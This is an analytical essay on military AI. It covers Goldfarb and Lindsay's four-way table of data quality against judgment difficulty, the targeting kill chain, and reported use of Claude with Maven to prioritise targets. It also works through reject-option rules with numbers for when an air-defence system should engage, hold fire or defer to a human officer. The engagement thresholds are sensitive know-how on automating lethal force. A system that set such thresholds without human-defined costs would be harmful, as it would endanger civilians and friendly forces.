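# Data quality, judgment difficulty and who decides in war: people or machines

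## The parts of a military decision

Armed forces have handed work to machines for well over a century, and the machines now include software that identifies targets, ranks them and helps to plan attacks. Commanders and governments therefore have to settle which decisions a machine may take, which a person must take, and which the two should take together. The best-known answer comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a former US Navy intelligence officer. They think the choice depends on how good the available data are and how hard the judgment is to specify in advance, and they sort military tasks into a four-way table on this basis. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that war tends to make the data worse and the judgment harder to specify, so armies that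 rely on AI will need their people more. The table rests on the simpler idea that a decision has parts, and that a machine can take over one part without taking over the rest.

### Data, prediction, judgment, action

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into four parts. Data provide information about the world. Prediction fills in what the data leave out, such as what a blurred image shows or where a unit will be in an hour. Judgment determines what matters and how much, including how bad each kind of mistake would be. Action carries out the choice. Military writers describe much the same sequence as the OODA loop, whose steps (observe, orient, decide, act) correspond in order to data, prediction, judgment and action. The loop is only a rough guide, because in a working headquarters the phases happen at the same time and every action changes the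 world, which produces new data.

In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, Lindsay and Goldfarb use the example of carrying an umbrella. A machine with records of past weather can estimate the chance of rain, but a person must decide whether getting wet is bad enough to justify carrying an umbrella all day. Two people who accept the same forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain can choose differently because one is going to a job interview and the other to the gym.

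People usually predict and judge at the same time, so they seldom notice that the two are separate steps. Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer, made this point in *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, his review in The Strategy Bridge of a book by Goldfarb and two Toronto colleagues, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans. An organisation that hands prediction to a machine has to separate the two steps, perhaps for the first time.

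*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives exact meanings to "prediction" and "judgment". In standard decision theory, a person chooses an action x from a set X, and the payoff, u(x, θ), depends on θ, a state of the world that the person cannot observe. A prediction is a signal s about that state. The person uses it to update their beliefs from F(θ) to F(θ | s), then picks the action with the highest average payoff under the new beliefs. Standard theory assumes that the person already knows the payoffs. The paper drops that assumption and defines judgment as working out what each action is worth in each state, which takes time and effort.

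Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be easy. When it is unsure, it also has to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a fraudulent payment. A fraud score provides neither figure, and it isn't always obvious who should provide them. In radiology, the economists' other example, a machine may estimate a one-in-three chance that a liver mass is malignant, but it is unclear whether the radiologist or someone involved later in the patient's care is best placed to weigh a biopsy against waiting.

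### Cheap prediction and its complements

The economists arrived at this division by asking what AI makes cheaper. *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) recalls that computer chips made arithmetic cheap, and people then found uses for it in work that had not seemed arithmetical, such as photography. Machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, did the same for prediction. Their best example is the self-driving car. Engineers began with rules such as "if an object is in front of the car, then brake", but the rules never covered every situation. In the early 2000s, several research groups instead had the machine predict, from camera images and laser measurements, what a human driver would do.

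*Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) argues that language models, although they write and converse, are still prediction machines and depend on data and human judgment as much as earlier tools did. This is right about the mechanism, since a language model produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. It is less helpful for classifying the output. A model that ranks fifty targets by importance has produced something that looks very like judgment. According to the 2017 article, however, a machine with enough examples of people's choices can learn to predict the choice a person would make. On that reading, the ranking is a forecast of what the commander would want, and it can be wrong as any forecast can.

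In economics, a substitute replaces a good, and a complement is something people use along with it. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay adds the example of the car, which replaced the horse-drawn carriage and created demand for roads, repair shops and gas stations. Machine prediction is a substitute for human prediction. On this argument, data and judgment are complements to machine prediction, so demand for them rises as prediction gets cheaper.

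A small case with invented numbers shows why. A commander can strike a convoy or leave it alone, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The convoy is equally likely to carry ammunition or fuel. The staff haven't thought through what destroying either load would achieve, so they know only that a strike on either is as likely to turn out well (+10) as badly (−20). The average is −5, so the commander leaves the convoy alone. If a perfect sensor now reports that the load is fuel, the decision stays the same, because a strike on fuel still averages −5. Suppose instead that the staff have no sensor but do the thinking, and conclude that hitting ammunition is worth +10 while hitting fuel, which a town's hospital depends on, is worth −20. They don't know which load the convoy carries, so a strike still averages −5 and the commander again leaves it alone. The commander needs both the sensor and the thinking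 to strike the ammunition and spare the fuel, for an average gain of 5. If the effort of thinking outweighed that gain, the staff would do better to skip it, and the sensor would be useless to them.

In the economists' model, prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) found that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. The 2019 chapter also assumes that only humans can judge, as a starting point for its model. The economics therefore gives good grounds for expecting some human judgment to become more valuable in war, but it does not show that this holds for every officer now in the chain, or that armies will keep people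 where they are most valuable.

### Weapons that act and software that advises

To go from data to action without a person deciding each case, a machine must do all four steps: collect the data, make a prediction, apply a judgment and act. A person still makes the judgment, but does so in advance and writes it down as a rule, which the machine applies to every case.

Lindsay uses this difference to split military AI into two classes, in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Automated weapons can select or engage some targets by themselves once someone has activated them. This class is old and includes nineteenth-century naval mines that exploded on contact, homing torpedoes, heat-seeking missiles, and air defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot, which have long had fully automatic modes. Decision support systems give people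 intelligence, options or recommendations but do not act themselves. They include Maven, the US military's targeting software, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, which American planners used with Maven in Iran to sort information and prioritise targets. Lindsay also puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, known from the war in Gaza, in this class.

Public debate has focused on autonomous weapons, but much of the AI used in the recent Middle Eastern wars has been decision support, which leaves the decision to a person. This distinction is useful but formal, because it doesn't depend on how long that person looks at a recommendation or whether they could tell a good one from a bad one.

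### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Targeting means choosing what to act against and matching a suitable means to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about early enough to schedule, usually three to four days ahead. It has six phases: the commander sets objectives, the staff develop and prioritise targets, they analyse which capabilities would produce the desired effect, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late to schedule, sometimes with only minutes to spare. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which the joint doctrine of the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) also lists. Soldiers call this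 sequence the "kill chain". *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) describes AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that have shortened it.

Suppose a drone detects a vehicle that could be a mobile missile launcher. Finding it depends mostly on data, but some judgment came first, because commanders had already told the staff which targets mattered most and where to look. Under the doctrine, nobody should task a sensor without an idea of what it may collect.

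To fix the target, the staff turn more sensors on the vehicle, combine the results, and establish what it is and exactly where it is. This is prediction in the economists' sense, and it gets harder as the staff move from whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, to what type it is, to what its crew intends. Sensors register what a thing looks like but often not its function, and the Air Force concedes that working out the function can involve speculation. Someone also has to judge how certain the identification must be, which can't be determined from sensor data. The staff then track the vehicle to keep it in view. After any gap in the sightings, they must predict whether the vehicle they see now is the one they saw before, and if they lose it they go back to fixing, or even to finding. Following one vehicle can mean taking a drone away from something else, so someone has to make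 a small, hurried judgment about priorities.

Most of the judgment falls in the step that the doctrine calls "target", which can also take the longest. The staff choose the effect they want, pick a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Some of this is prediction, especially the estimate of civilian harm. Deciding how much harm the destruction of one launcher would justify is a value judgment. The rules and the list record earlier judgments, and the officer who approves the strike makes a new one for the particular case. That officer's rank varies. The doctrine places the authority to engage with the command post that has the best picture of the situation, but for certain sensitive targets that authority may lie above the commander of the whole joint force.

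In the engage step, someone confirms once more that the vehicle is hostile, and the weapon's operator receives the order and fires. Sensors then gather data on the result, analysts use the data to infer whether the strike had the intended effect, and a commander decides whether to strike again. Prediction is involved throughout this chain, and the Air Force calls targeting "inherently estimative and anticipatory". A tool that speeds up prediction can therefore affect every step, including those where a person signs off.

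### The order in which machines took over

According to Goldfarb and Lindsay, industrial armies first mechanised action, the last step in the decision loop, using engines to move troops and guns to deliver fire from a distance. Digital technology then automated much of the observing, through sensors and communications that let commanders follow events far away. AI has now begun to interpret what the sensors collect. Each step created work for people elsewhere. Armies with inaccurate weapons compensated with massed volleys and area bombing, which took enormous forces. Guided munitions let smaller forces do more, but they needed a more elaborate system of command to direct them, and the new sensors produced more information than analysts could read, which is a large part of why armed forces want AI.

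The sequence is a tendency with exceptions. Contact mines, which are older than the aeroplane, sense and act with nobody present. During the Vietnam War, the American system Igloo White already fed intelligence data into a central computer to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines, though Vietnamese decoys often fooled it.

Judgment would be the next part to be automated. In a 2022 Georgia Tech article, Lindsay asked when that would happen, or whether some components of judgment will never be automated. Goldfarb has co-written two rather different answers. With Lindsay, he wrote in The National Interest that strategy and leadership cannot be automated. Earlier, with Agrawal and colleagues, he expected the number of tasks whose judgment is hard to describe to shrink as the cost of prediction falls, and called the human share of a task a "moving target". The two answers are compatible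 if war rarely provides the long record of similar choices, made in similar conditions, that a machine needs to learn how people choose. Such a record exists for scheduling meetings by email but not for deciding whether to widen a war. An air-defence crew that has faced the same type of drone every night for a year may be getting close to having one.

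## The four combinations of data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 table gives a military example for each of the four combinations of data and judgment. Judgment is "defined" if someone can write it down in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

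By 2022 Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing of "quality data" and "clear judgment" instead of "plentiful" data and "defined" judgment. "Clear" means much the same as "defined", but "quality" is better than "plentiful" because an army can have a lot of data that is stale, mislabelled or planted by the enemy. The reasoning behind the 2020 table already called for relevant, unbiased and unmanipulated data, so the new wording mostly brings the label into line with the argument. However, it makes the intelligence example fit less well. The table puts intelligence work in the "plentiful" column, yet the 2020 paper describes intelligence data as hard to interpret, with missing or misleading information about where it came from. If quality is the test, much intelligence work belongs in the other column, where people have the advantage.

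### A task for each combination

Spare parts for a fleet of army trucks are a simple case of good data and defined judgment. The depot has years of records on which parts failed, at what mileage, and how long the supplier took to replace them. A logistics officer has to weigh the cost of idle trucks against the cost of holding more stock, but can do that once, for example by ruling that a unit may run out of filters in no more than one week in a hundred. The machine then forecasts demand and places the orders. Nobody needs to review each order, because the officer would give the same answer every time. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that this kind of automation encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top, since one person's judgment now covers thousands of cases.

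The 2022 article has a civilian example, highlighted in Georgia Tech's account, of self-driving trucks run by the mining company Rio Tinto. The maps and traffic patterns are abundant and predictable, and people step in mainly when a road is closed or blocked. Unlike the mine, even routine military administration faces an enemy trying to disrupt it. In The National Interest, the two authors concede that logistics and personnel work are "full of friction". They write that just-in-time resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure in 2022 to plan for determined Ukrainian resistance.

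When the data are good but the judgment is hard, a machine can make the prediction but a person has to decide what it means. For example, an intelligence section might watch a border district through drone video, using software trained on thousands of hours of footage to flag unusual gatherings of vehicles. If the section's orders change from protecting a supply road to protecting a local election, forty pickup trucks outside a school that looked like a possible ambush party last week may now belong to voters. The software still counts trucks accurately, but a person has to notice that the section now needs different information. This is why Goldfarb and Lindsay say that people in such teams must put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the machine. They see the same pattern in medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, which a developer could write into the software. But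 treatment for diabetes or depression varies so much between patients that it is better to show the doctor the prediction and leave the choice open.

The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* describes a similar division of labour in NGC2, the US Army's new command software. Machines take over more of the work of sorting data, spotting anomalies and drafting possible explanations, while soldiers concentrate on what the picture means, what the risks are and how to act.

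A clear goal combined with poor data is more dangerous, because the machine will fully pursue the goal on wrong information. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is a weapon that mistakes civilians or friendly troops for the enemy and fires. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project for automated defences against ballistic missiles, had the same problem on a much larger scale. Its goal of destroying incoming warheads was clear, but the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the project's computing panel over the software. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his objection that programmers would have to guess the characteristics of warheads and decoys that nobody could observe before the battle, and that the enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions either. In earlier wars programmers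 had fixed such mistakes in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

Iron Dome has much the same goal and does run in automatic mode. The rockets it faces are of familiar types and are fired often enough for its makers to learn from them, so missile defence can fall in either column depending on the missile. "Automation risk" is also an odd label compared with the other three, because it identifies a danger, not who should do the work. An army facing this risk can collect better data, narrow the rule until the data support it, pass the case to a person, or hold its fire.

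Decisions about widening a war usually combine poor data with hard judgment. Suppose a government is considering strikes on a neighbouring country that supplies its enemy. There are few comparable cases, the leaders on the other side hide their intentions, and the government's own ministers disagree about what the strikes are for. Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that states that want more influence will probably have to accept a greater risk of war, while states that prize stability will have to give up some influence. Better forecasts would help the ministers estimate how much risk the strikes would add, but the ministers would still have to decide how much risk to accept for more influence.

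Goldfarb and Lindsay divide command into defining the mission, managing operations and motivating people. Defining the mission includes setting the objectives and the limits on force. This is a political and moral matter, and they think AI helps little with it. Management mixes judgment with prediction, so AI can do some of it. They reserve motivation for people, because soldiers who act on their own initiative need to understand why they are fighting.

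The truck depot can automate its orders because its records are good enough, given the consequences of a wrong order. Readers sometimes take the table to require more than this. King (2023), in *AI At War*, summarises Goldfarb and Lindsay as saying that AI is best for "simple decisions with perfect data", but no army has perfect data, even about routine supplies such as filters.

### Eight conditions for machine learning

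*War Is from Mars* breaks the broad headings of "data" and "judgment" into eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. The conditions come from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and Lindsay checked whether war meets each one.

| Condition | Does war meet it? |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Rarely. Hundreds of factors interact. |
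| Large digital data sets pair inputs with outputs | Only in part. Ranges and exercises supply examples for some tactics, but combat brings surprises. |
| Goals are clear, and feedback shows progress towards them | Rarely. Goals are vague, disputed and changeable, so armies fall back on measuring their own performance. |
| The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense | No. Most command decisions need both. |
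| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | No. Commanders press their staff for reasons, and courts martial may examine them later. |
| Users tolerate errors and don't need the best possible answer | Often. Commanders accept some error, though much less in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. |
| What the machine learns does not change quickly | No. Even on the static fronts of the First World War, both sides kept changing weapons and doctrine. |
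| The task needs no special dexterity or mobility | No. Fighting is physical, and staff officers also travel to inspect and fix local problems. |

War as a whole therefore meets only one of the eight conditions, and that one has exceptions. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the seventh condition will be harder to meet, because a machine's training goes out of date sooner when war changes faster.

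Armed forces nevertheless use automated sensors, armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they detect a target. Lindsay's explanation is that no war is complete anarchy. Geography, shared infrastructure, custom and law limit what combatants do, and armies break complicated operations down into standard steps, scripts and templates. A task that institutions have made this regular can meet many of the conditions, as in the truck depot example. The score of one in eight describes war in general and is a poor guide to any particular task.

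Two of the conditions are also dated. Language models can now work through long arguments that draw on wide background knowledge, and they can explain an answer on request, although the explanation may not match how they reached it. Better models don't remove the difficulty of a disputed war aim or an enemy who changes tactics, because those difficulties come from war itself. But the four-way table leaves out how capable the machine is. If a better model can get a reliable answer from thinner data, some data that was classed as poor becomes good enough to use.

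### Why people would matter more

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. They treat judgment as an economic complement to prediction, so more prediction makes judgment more valuable, and they expect few combat tasks to belong in the automation category. In the other categories, someone must decide what to do about each new prediction. Much of this work will fall to junior personnel, who will have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it would serve the mission.

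If AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The opponent can turn good data into poor data by poisoning it or by adopting tactics that are hard to detect. It can also make a clear judgment difficult by presenting targets that are morally harder to attack or by challenging the rules under which an army uses force. A task that an army has safely automated may therefore not stay safe to automate, and someone has to notice when the data gets worse or the judgment gets harder.

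The argument is weakest on how common hard tasks are. Goldfarb and Lindsay infer this from the general character of war rather than from a count of tasks. Armed forces spend a great deal of their time on supply, pay, maintenance and paperwork, where Goldfarb and Lindsay see the best prospects for automation. Goldfarb's economic research with Agrawal and colleagues limits the claim further. They found that in complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether the prediction makes automation possible. Where it does, a rule set by one officer may replace the judgment of hundreds of clerks. The 2022 article, in a passage reproduced by the website OODA Loop, calls the overall effect of AI on decision-making "indeterminate". The claim is therefore persuasive for combat and strategy, but much less so for an armed force as a whole.

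### Where the table runs into trouble

Good data and easy judgments tend to occur together. An organisation that keeps tidy records has usually also settled what it wants, and Lindsay accepts in *War Is from Mars* that both depend on institutions. If institutions explained everything, most tasks would fall on the diagonal from logistics to strategy, and the other two cells would be almost empty. Judgment also affects the data, since commanders choose which areas drones observe. Better data can in turn make a judgment harder. Deciding whether to strike an enemy truck is more difficult when a sharper image shows children in the back. An analysis published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicts that machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly hard to distinguish.

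Lindsay replies that the degree of institutionalisation is the deeper explanation, and that it works through data and judgment. It is still useful in practice to keep the two apart, because problems with them need different fixes. More sensors won't settle a quarrel between ministers over war aims, and if a missile can't tell one truck from another, even a perfectly clear order won't help.

Many tasks also do not fit in one cell. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a drone demonstration on a Ukrainian range. The pilot locked onto a target and let go of the controls, and simple software kept the drone centred on a patch of pixels until it hit. Developers wanted this because jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Choosing the target takes judgment, but following the pixels takes almost none, and the camera supplies all the data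 the software needs. Lindsay would consider "the strike" too coarse a unit. In *War Is from Mars*, he recommends dividing each application into smaller tasks and asking which of them a machine can do, and he doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category.

This is sound advice, but it gives no rule for when to stop dividing, and each division has a drawback. Once the Ukrainian pilot gives up control, nobody may be able to reconsider if a bystander walks up to the target. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that human judgment can be so far from the outcome that it no longer serves safety, responsibility or dignity, and that AI agents which combine battlefield data for targeting have reached that point. The paper describes how far is too far as one of the most important questions still open in the debate.

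Dividing the work can also give the machine more of the judgment than anyone intended. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which aircraft have minutes of fuel left, the AI highlights one building, and the commander considers only that building. The commander may weigh the visible options perfectly and never learn that the software filtered out a better one. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that proper teaming includes auditing the machine. That would work if the auditors checked what the software discarded as well as what it displayed, and they would have to do so before the aircraft took off.

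The table does not directly show how much depends on a decision, because its judgment axis measures only how hard a judgment is to specify. A rule for returning misaddressed parcels and a rule for launching missiles on warning of an attack are both easy to write down, and both might have good data most of the time. Lindsay treats tolerance for error as part of judgment, which is formally correct because judgment includes how bad each kind of mistake would be. But the axis leaves this out, so a numerical decision rule has to include it separately.

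The four combinations also leave out time. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Seven officers would have had to work all 24 hours without a break to give each target ten minutes of one officer's attention. The work counts as "human-machine teaming" whether or not those officers existed. Goldfarb and Lindsay respond to talk of machine-speed war by arguing that opponents will adapt and conflicts will drag on. This may well be true of a war as a whole, but it is little help to a headquarters handling that many targets on the first day.

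Their text discusses human error. They write that "judgment is hard", cite research on the psychological obstacles to it, and blame Russia's intelligence failures in 2022 more on insular leaders than on bad data. But none of this affects which cell of their table a task falls into. Collins, in *People should use their judgment … except they’re often lousy at it*, quotes a finding that experts improve when they receive a statistical model's advice, but the model alone still does better. The remedy quoted there is to record how often human overrides beat the algorithm. Armed forces have little such evidence. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), a study comparing West Point with the general public, notes how little behavioural research there is on automation bias in military settings.

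Poor data handicap people too, so a machine's failure at a task doesn't show that a person would succeed. Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that the title of their table refers to "comparative advantages". In economics, a person who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage where the gap is smallest, and the two get more done if the person takes that work. This defence depends on machine time being scarce. If an army can run another copy of the software for almost nothing, it needn't save the machine for its best tasks, and only who does each task better matters.

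Sometimes that is the person. Another article in War on the Rocks describes American and Soviet operators who ignored or overruled early-warning alarms during the Cold War because they judged from experience that the machine's conclusion made no sense. These are probably the best cases for human advantage, with thin data, enormous stakes and decisions that depended on common sense. But they are a handful of remembered successes, and there is no matching count of the times an operator's instinct was wrong. The same article warns that automation erodes the experience these operators rely on, so their advantage may shrink as armies automate more routine work.

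There are reasons besides accuracy for leaving strategy to people. How much risk a country should run, and for what, has no recorded right answer, so no one can score a machine or a minister on it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's statement in The National Interest that "only humans can provide the answers" to such questions is partly a claim about who is entitled to choose. A government can fully accept that claim and still let a machine make the forecasts that inform the choice where the machine has the better record.

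## When a case should go to a person: a rule with numbers

The four-way table sorts whole tasks and doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. An officer also needs a way to tell whether a particular radar track can be left to the machine. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave engineers a basic answer by describing the best rule for a recognition system that can leave some cases undecided, which they call a reject option. The system classifies the clear cases and hands back the doubtful ones, so its designer can reduce errors by having it hand back more cases.

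*Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) gives a version of the rule for yes-or-no questions. It counts a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of d. The system answers "no" if the probability of "yes" is below d, answers "yes" if it is above 1 − d, and refers the case to a person otherwise. If d is 0.2, the system answers only when "yes" or "no" is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. If d is above one half, referral is never worthwhile, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time. Whoever uses the rule must know d beforehand. In medicine, d is based on the price of further tests and the harm from delayed treatment.

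This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is seldom true of weapons.

### An approaching aircraft

Air defence crews sometimes shoot at the wrong aircraft. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters in March during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Aircrews make the same mistake. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports the military's preliminary finding that an American pilot ejected on 4 December because another US aircraft had targeted the jet.

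Suppose a radar detects an aircraft heading for a base, and let p be the probability that it is hostile. Let W be the loss from shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft, and M the loss from letting an attacker through. Engaging is a mistake only if the aircraft is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. Holding fire is a mistake only if the aircraft is hostile, so its expected loss is pM. Sending the case to a person has an expected loss of H, from the delay and the person's own errors.

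Review is the cheapest option when H is smaller than both of the other losses. Rearranging the two conditions gives

H/M < p < 1 − H/W.

The system holds fire below this band and engages above it. Inside the band it defers, passing the case to a person, because its own expected loss is higher than the loss assigned to review. When W and M are both 1, this becomes Bartlett and Wegkamp's rule, with H in place of d.

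Suppose a wrong engagement carries a penalty of 100, a missed attacker 10 and a review 3. A case should then go to a person when the probability that the target is an attacker is between 3/10 and 1 − 3/100, or between 0.30 and 0.97.

| p | Loss from engaging | Loss from holding fire | Best choice if H = 3 | Best choice if H = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | Review | Hold fire |
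| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | Review | Review |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | Review | Engage |
| 0.98 | 2 | 9.8 | Engage | Engage |

The last column shows the effect of time pressure. If drones are arriving every minute, time an officer spends on one is lost for the others, and H might rise to 8. The band then shrinks to between 0.80 and 0.92. The system now ignores the aircraft at 0.50 and fires at the one at 0.95, though a person would have looked at both on a quieter night. Once H passes WM/(W + M), which is 9.09 here, the band vanishes, and the system fires at anything above a single cut-off of 0.909 and ignores the rest.

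The ratio H/W is the largest chance of a wrong engagement that the army will accept without a human check, in this case 3 per cent. An army that can't quantify the burden of a review can set this percentage directly, or decide what share of cases its officers have time to review. Either choice leads to a rule of the same form.

H also depends on how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer questions itself or refer them to a queue of human experts. It proves that the best policy compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the full cost of a referral, including the extra waiting it causes for later questions. As the queue grows, the model should answer some questions that it would have referred if the experts were idle. In the air-defence example, if each aircraft waiting for review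 adds 1 to H, then H is 3 when the queue is empty, 8 when five are waiting and 10 when seven are. At 10, the system should send no more. Under these costs, the correct policy would therefore send the officers no new cases in the busiest minutes of the attack.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's approach assigns the same penalty to every referral. Research on "learning to defer" instead uses the record of a particular expert, who is better at some cases than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the machine should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. If asking does carry a penalty, it can be added to the expert's expected error. They also found that training the machine and the deferral rule together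 can help, because a simple model trained alone is fitted to all the cases, including those the expert already handles well, when it would do more good to focus it on the cases the expert tends to get wrong.

In the air-defence example, the officer's error rate changes which cases should go to review. Suppose the delay adds a loss of 1.1 and the officer misjudges one aircraft in ten, whether it is hostile or friendly. At p = 0.90, the expected loss from review is the 3 used above: 1.1 from the delay, 0.9 from attackers the officer lets through and 1.0 from friendly aircraft the officer shoots down. At p = 0.50, far more of the aircraft are friendly, so the expected loss from review by the same officer is 6.6, compared with 5 for holding fire. With this officer, review is the best option only when p is between about 0.58 and 0.98. In doubtful cases below that range, holding fire is better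 unless the officer is more accurate than this, and how accurate reviewers are has to be measured.

Reviewers may also have information that the machine lacks. An officer may have heard on the radio that a damaged fighter is returning without its transponder, which answers electronic challenges and identifies the aircraft as friendly. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deferral rule works best only if it can locate the cases in which the person would do better than the machine. If the person's advantage comes from information that the system never receives, the system generally cannot locate those cases. It can learn that the officer is right more often on average, but it can't detect that the officer has had a radio call about this particular aircraft. An army that relies on such knowledge has to let the officer step in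 without being asked, and the officer needs enough time and a good enough display to do so.

### When the stated probability is wrong

So far we have assumed that p is correct. Suppose instead that the system sets p at 0.98 for an aircraft when the true figure is 0.90. With H at 3, the limit is 0.97, so the system fires. It calculates an expected loss of 2, but the true expected loss is 10, compared with 9 for holding fire and 3 for a review. The system has therefore taken the worst of its three options without a person seeing the case.

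Stale data can cause this error. If engineers tuned the system on exercises in which half the aircraft were hostile, a radar reading that indicated a 0.98 probability of an attacker was 49 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a friendly aircraft. If attackers now make up only 15 per cent of the traffic, the same reading indicates a probability of about 0.90, even though the radar and the software work as well as before. If friendly aircraft outnumber attackers by a thousand to one, the probability is below 0.05. This difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift.

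The system has lost calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the aircraft that a calibrated system rates at 0.98, 98 per cent are hostile. As Nalisnick and colleagues stress, calibration always refers to some group of cases, and the choice of group matters. Suppose testers collect 1,000 aircraft rated at 0.98 and find that 980 were hostile. They then separate out the 100 aircraft tracked while a data link was failing, when the crew most needs an accurate rating. Of these, 90 were hostile, compared with 890 of the other 900. The system is calibrated overall but badly overconfident when the link fails.

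Calibration doesn't have to be perfect everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of a limit the probability falls on. If the system states 0.98 and the true probability is 0.995, the error does no harm, because the system should fire in either case. Errors matter when they move a case across a limit, so testers should spend most of their effort on cases near 0.30 and 0.97.

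Some error is unavoidable because nobody has exact probabilities in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade between errors and referrals when probabilities are inexact, and proposes a separate limit for each class of object. This did better on images that combined several remote sensors. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (2026) instead studies how to estimate and calibrate the expected loss itself. The system in the example would have to learn that firing has an expected loss of 10 in such cases, and an army could check that figure against the actual losses from its mistakes.

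None of these methods helps much with a case unlike anything in the records. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the known classes overlap, from novelty, where the case is too different from the training data. Broken sensors, gradual change and deliberate deception all produce novel cases. The band from 0.30 to 0.97 deals with ambiguity, but the classifier may give a new type of drone a confident score for no good reason. A separate filter can compare each case with the training data before the classifier runs. If the case is too different, its p means little, and it should go to a person or the battery should hold its fire.

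Poor data are therefore most dangerous when they leave the stated probability high. If jamming blurs the radar picture and the system then gives almost every aircraft a probability of 0.6, the system may be perfectly calibrated. The officers will have too many cases to review, but they will know that its classifications are uncertain.

### When the costs change

Judgment enters the rule through W and M. If the aircraft may be an airliner, the staff might raise W to 1,000. With H still at 3, the upper limit rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the aircraft with the false 0.98 goes to a person. The staff needn't be sure it is an airliner. If one non-hostile aircraft in ten on that route is an airliner and W is still 100 for the others, the average W is 190 and the limit is 0.984, which is still high enough to prevent the automatic shot.

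Whether the data are good enough also depends on W, because a higher W raises the standard they have to meet. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 100 automatic engagements would be wrong, testers need about 100 representative cases without an error. To show the same for 3 in 1,000, they need about 1,000 such cases. An army might collect 100 in a season of exercises, but collecting 1,000 in conditions like those of the coming war is much harder.

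The staff don't have to agree on an exact value for W. If one officer puts W at 50 and another at 200, their upper limits are 0.94 and 0.985. They disagree only about aircraft scoring between those limits, and they can send all of those to a person. If most traffic scores below 0.10 or above 0.99, a rough judgment of W is enough to automate most of the work.

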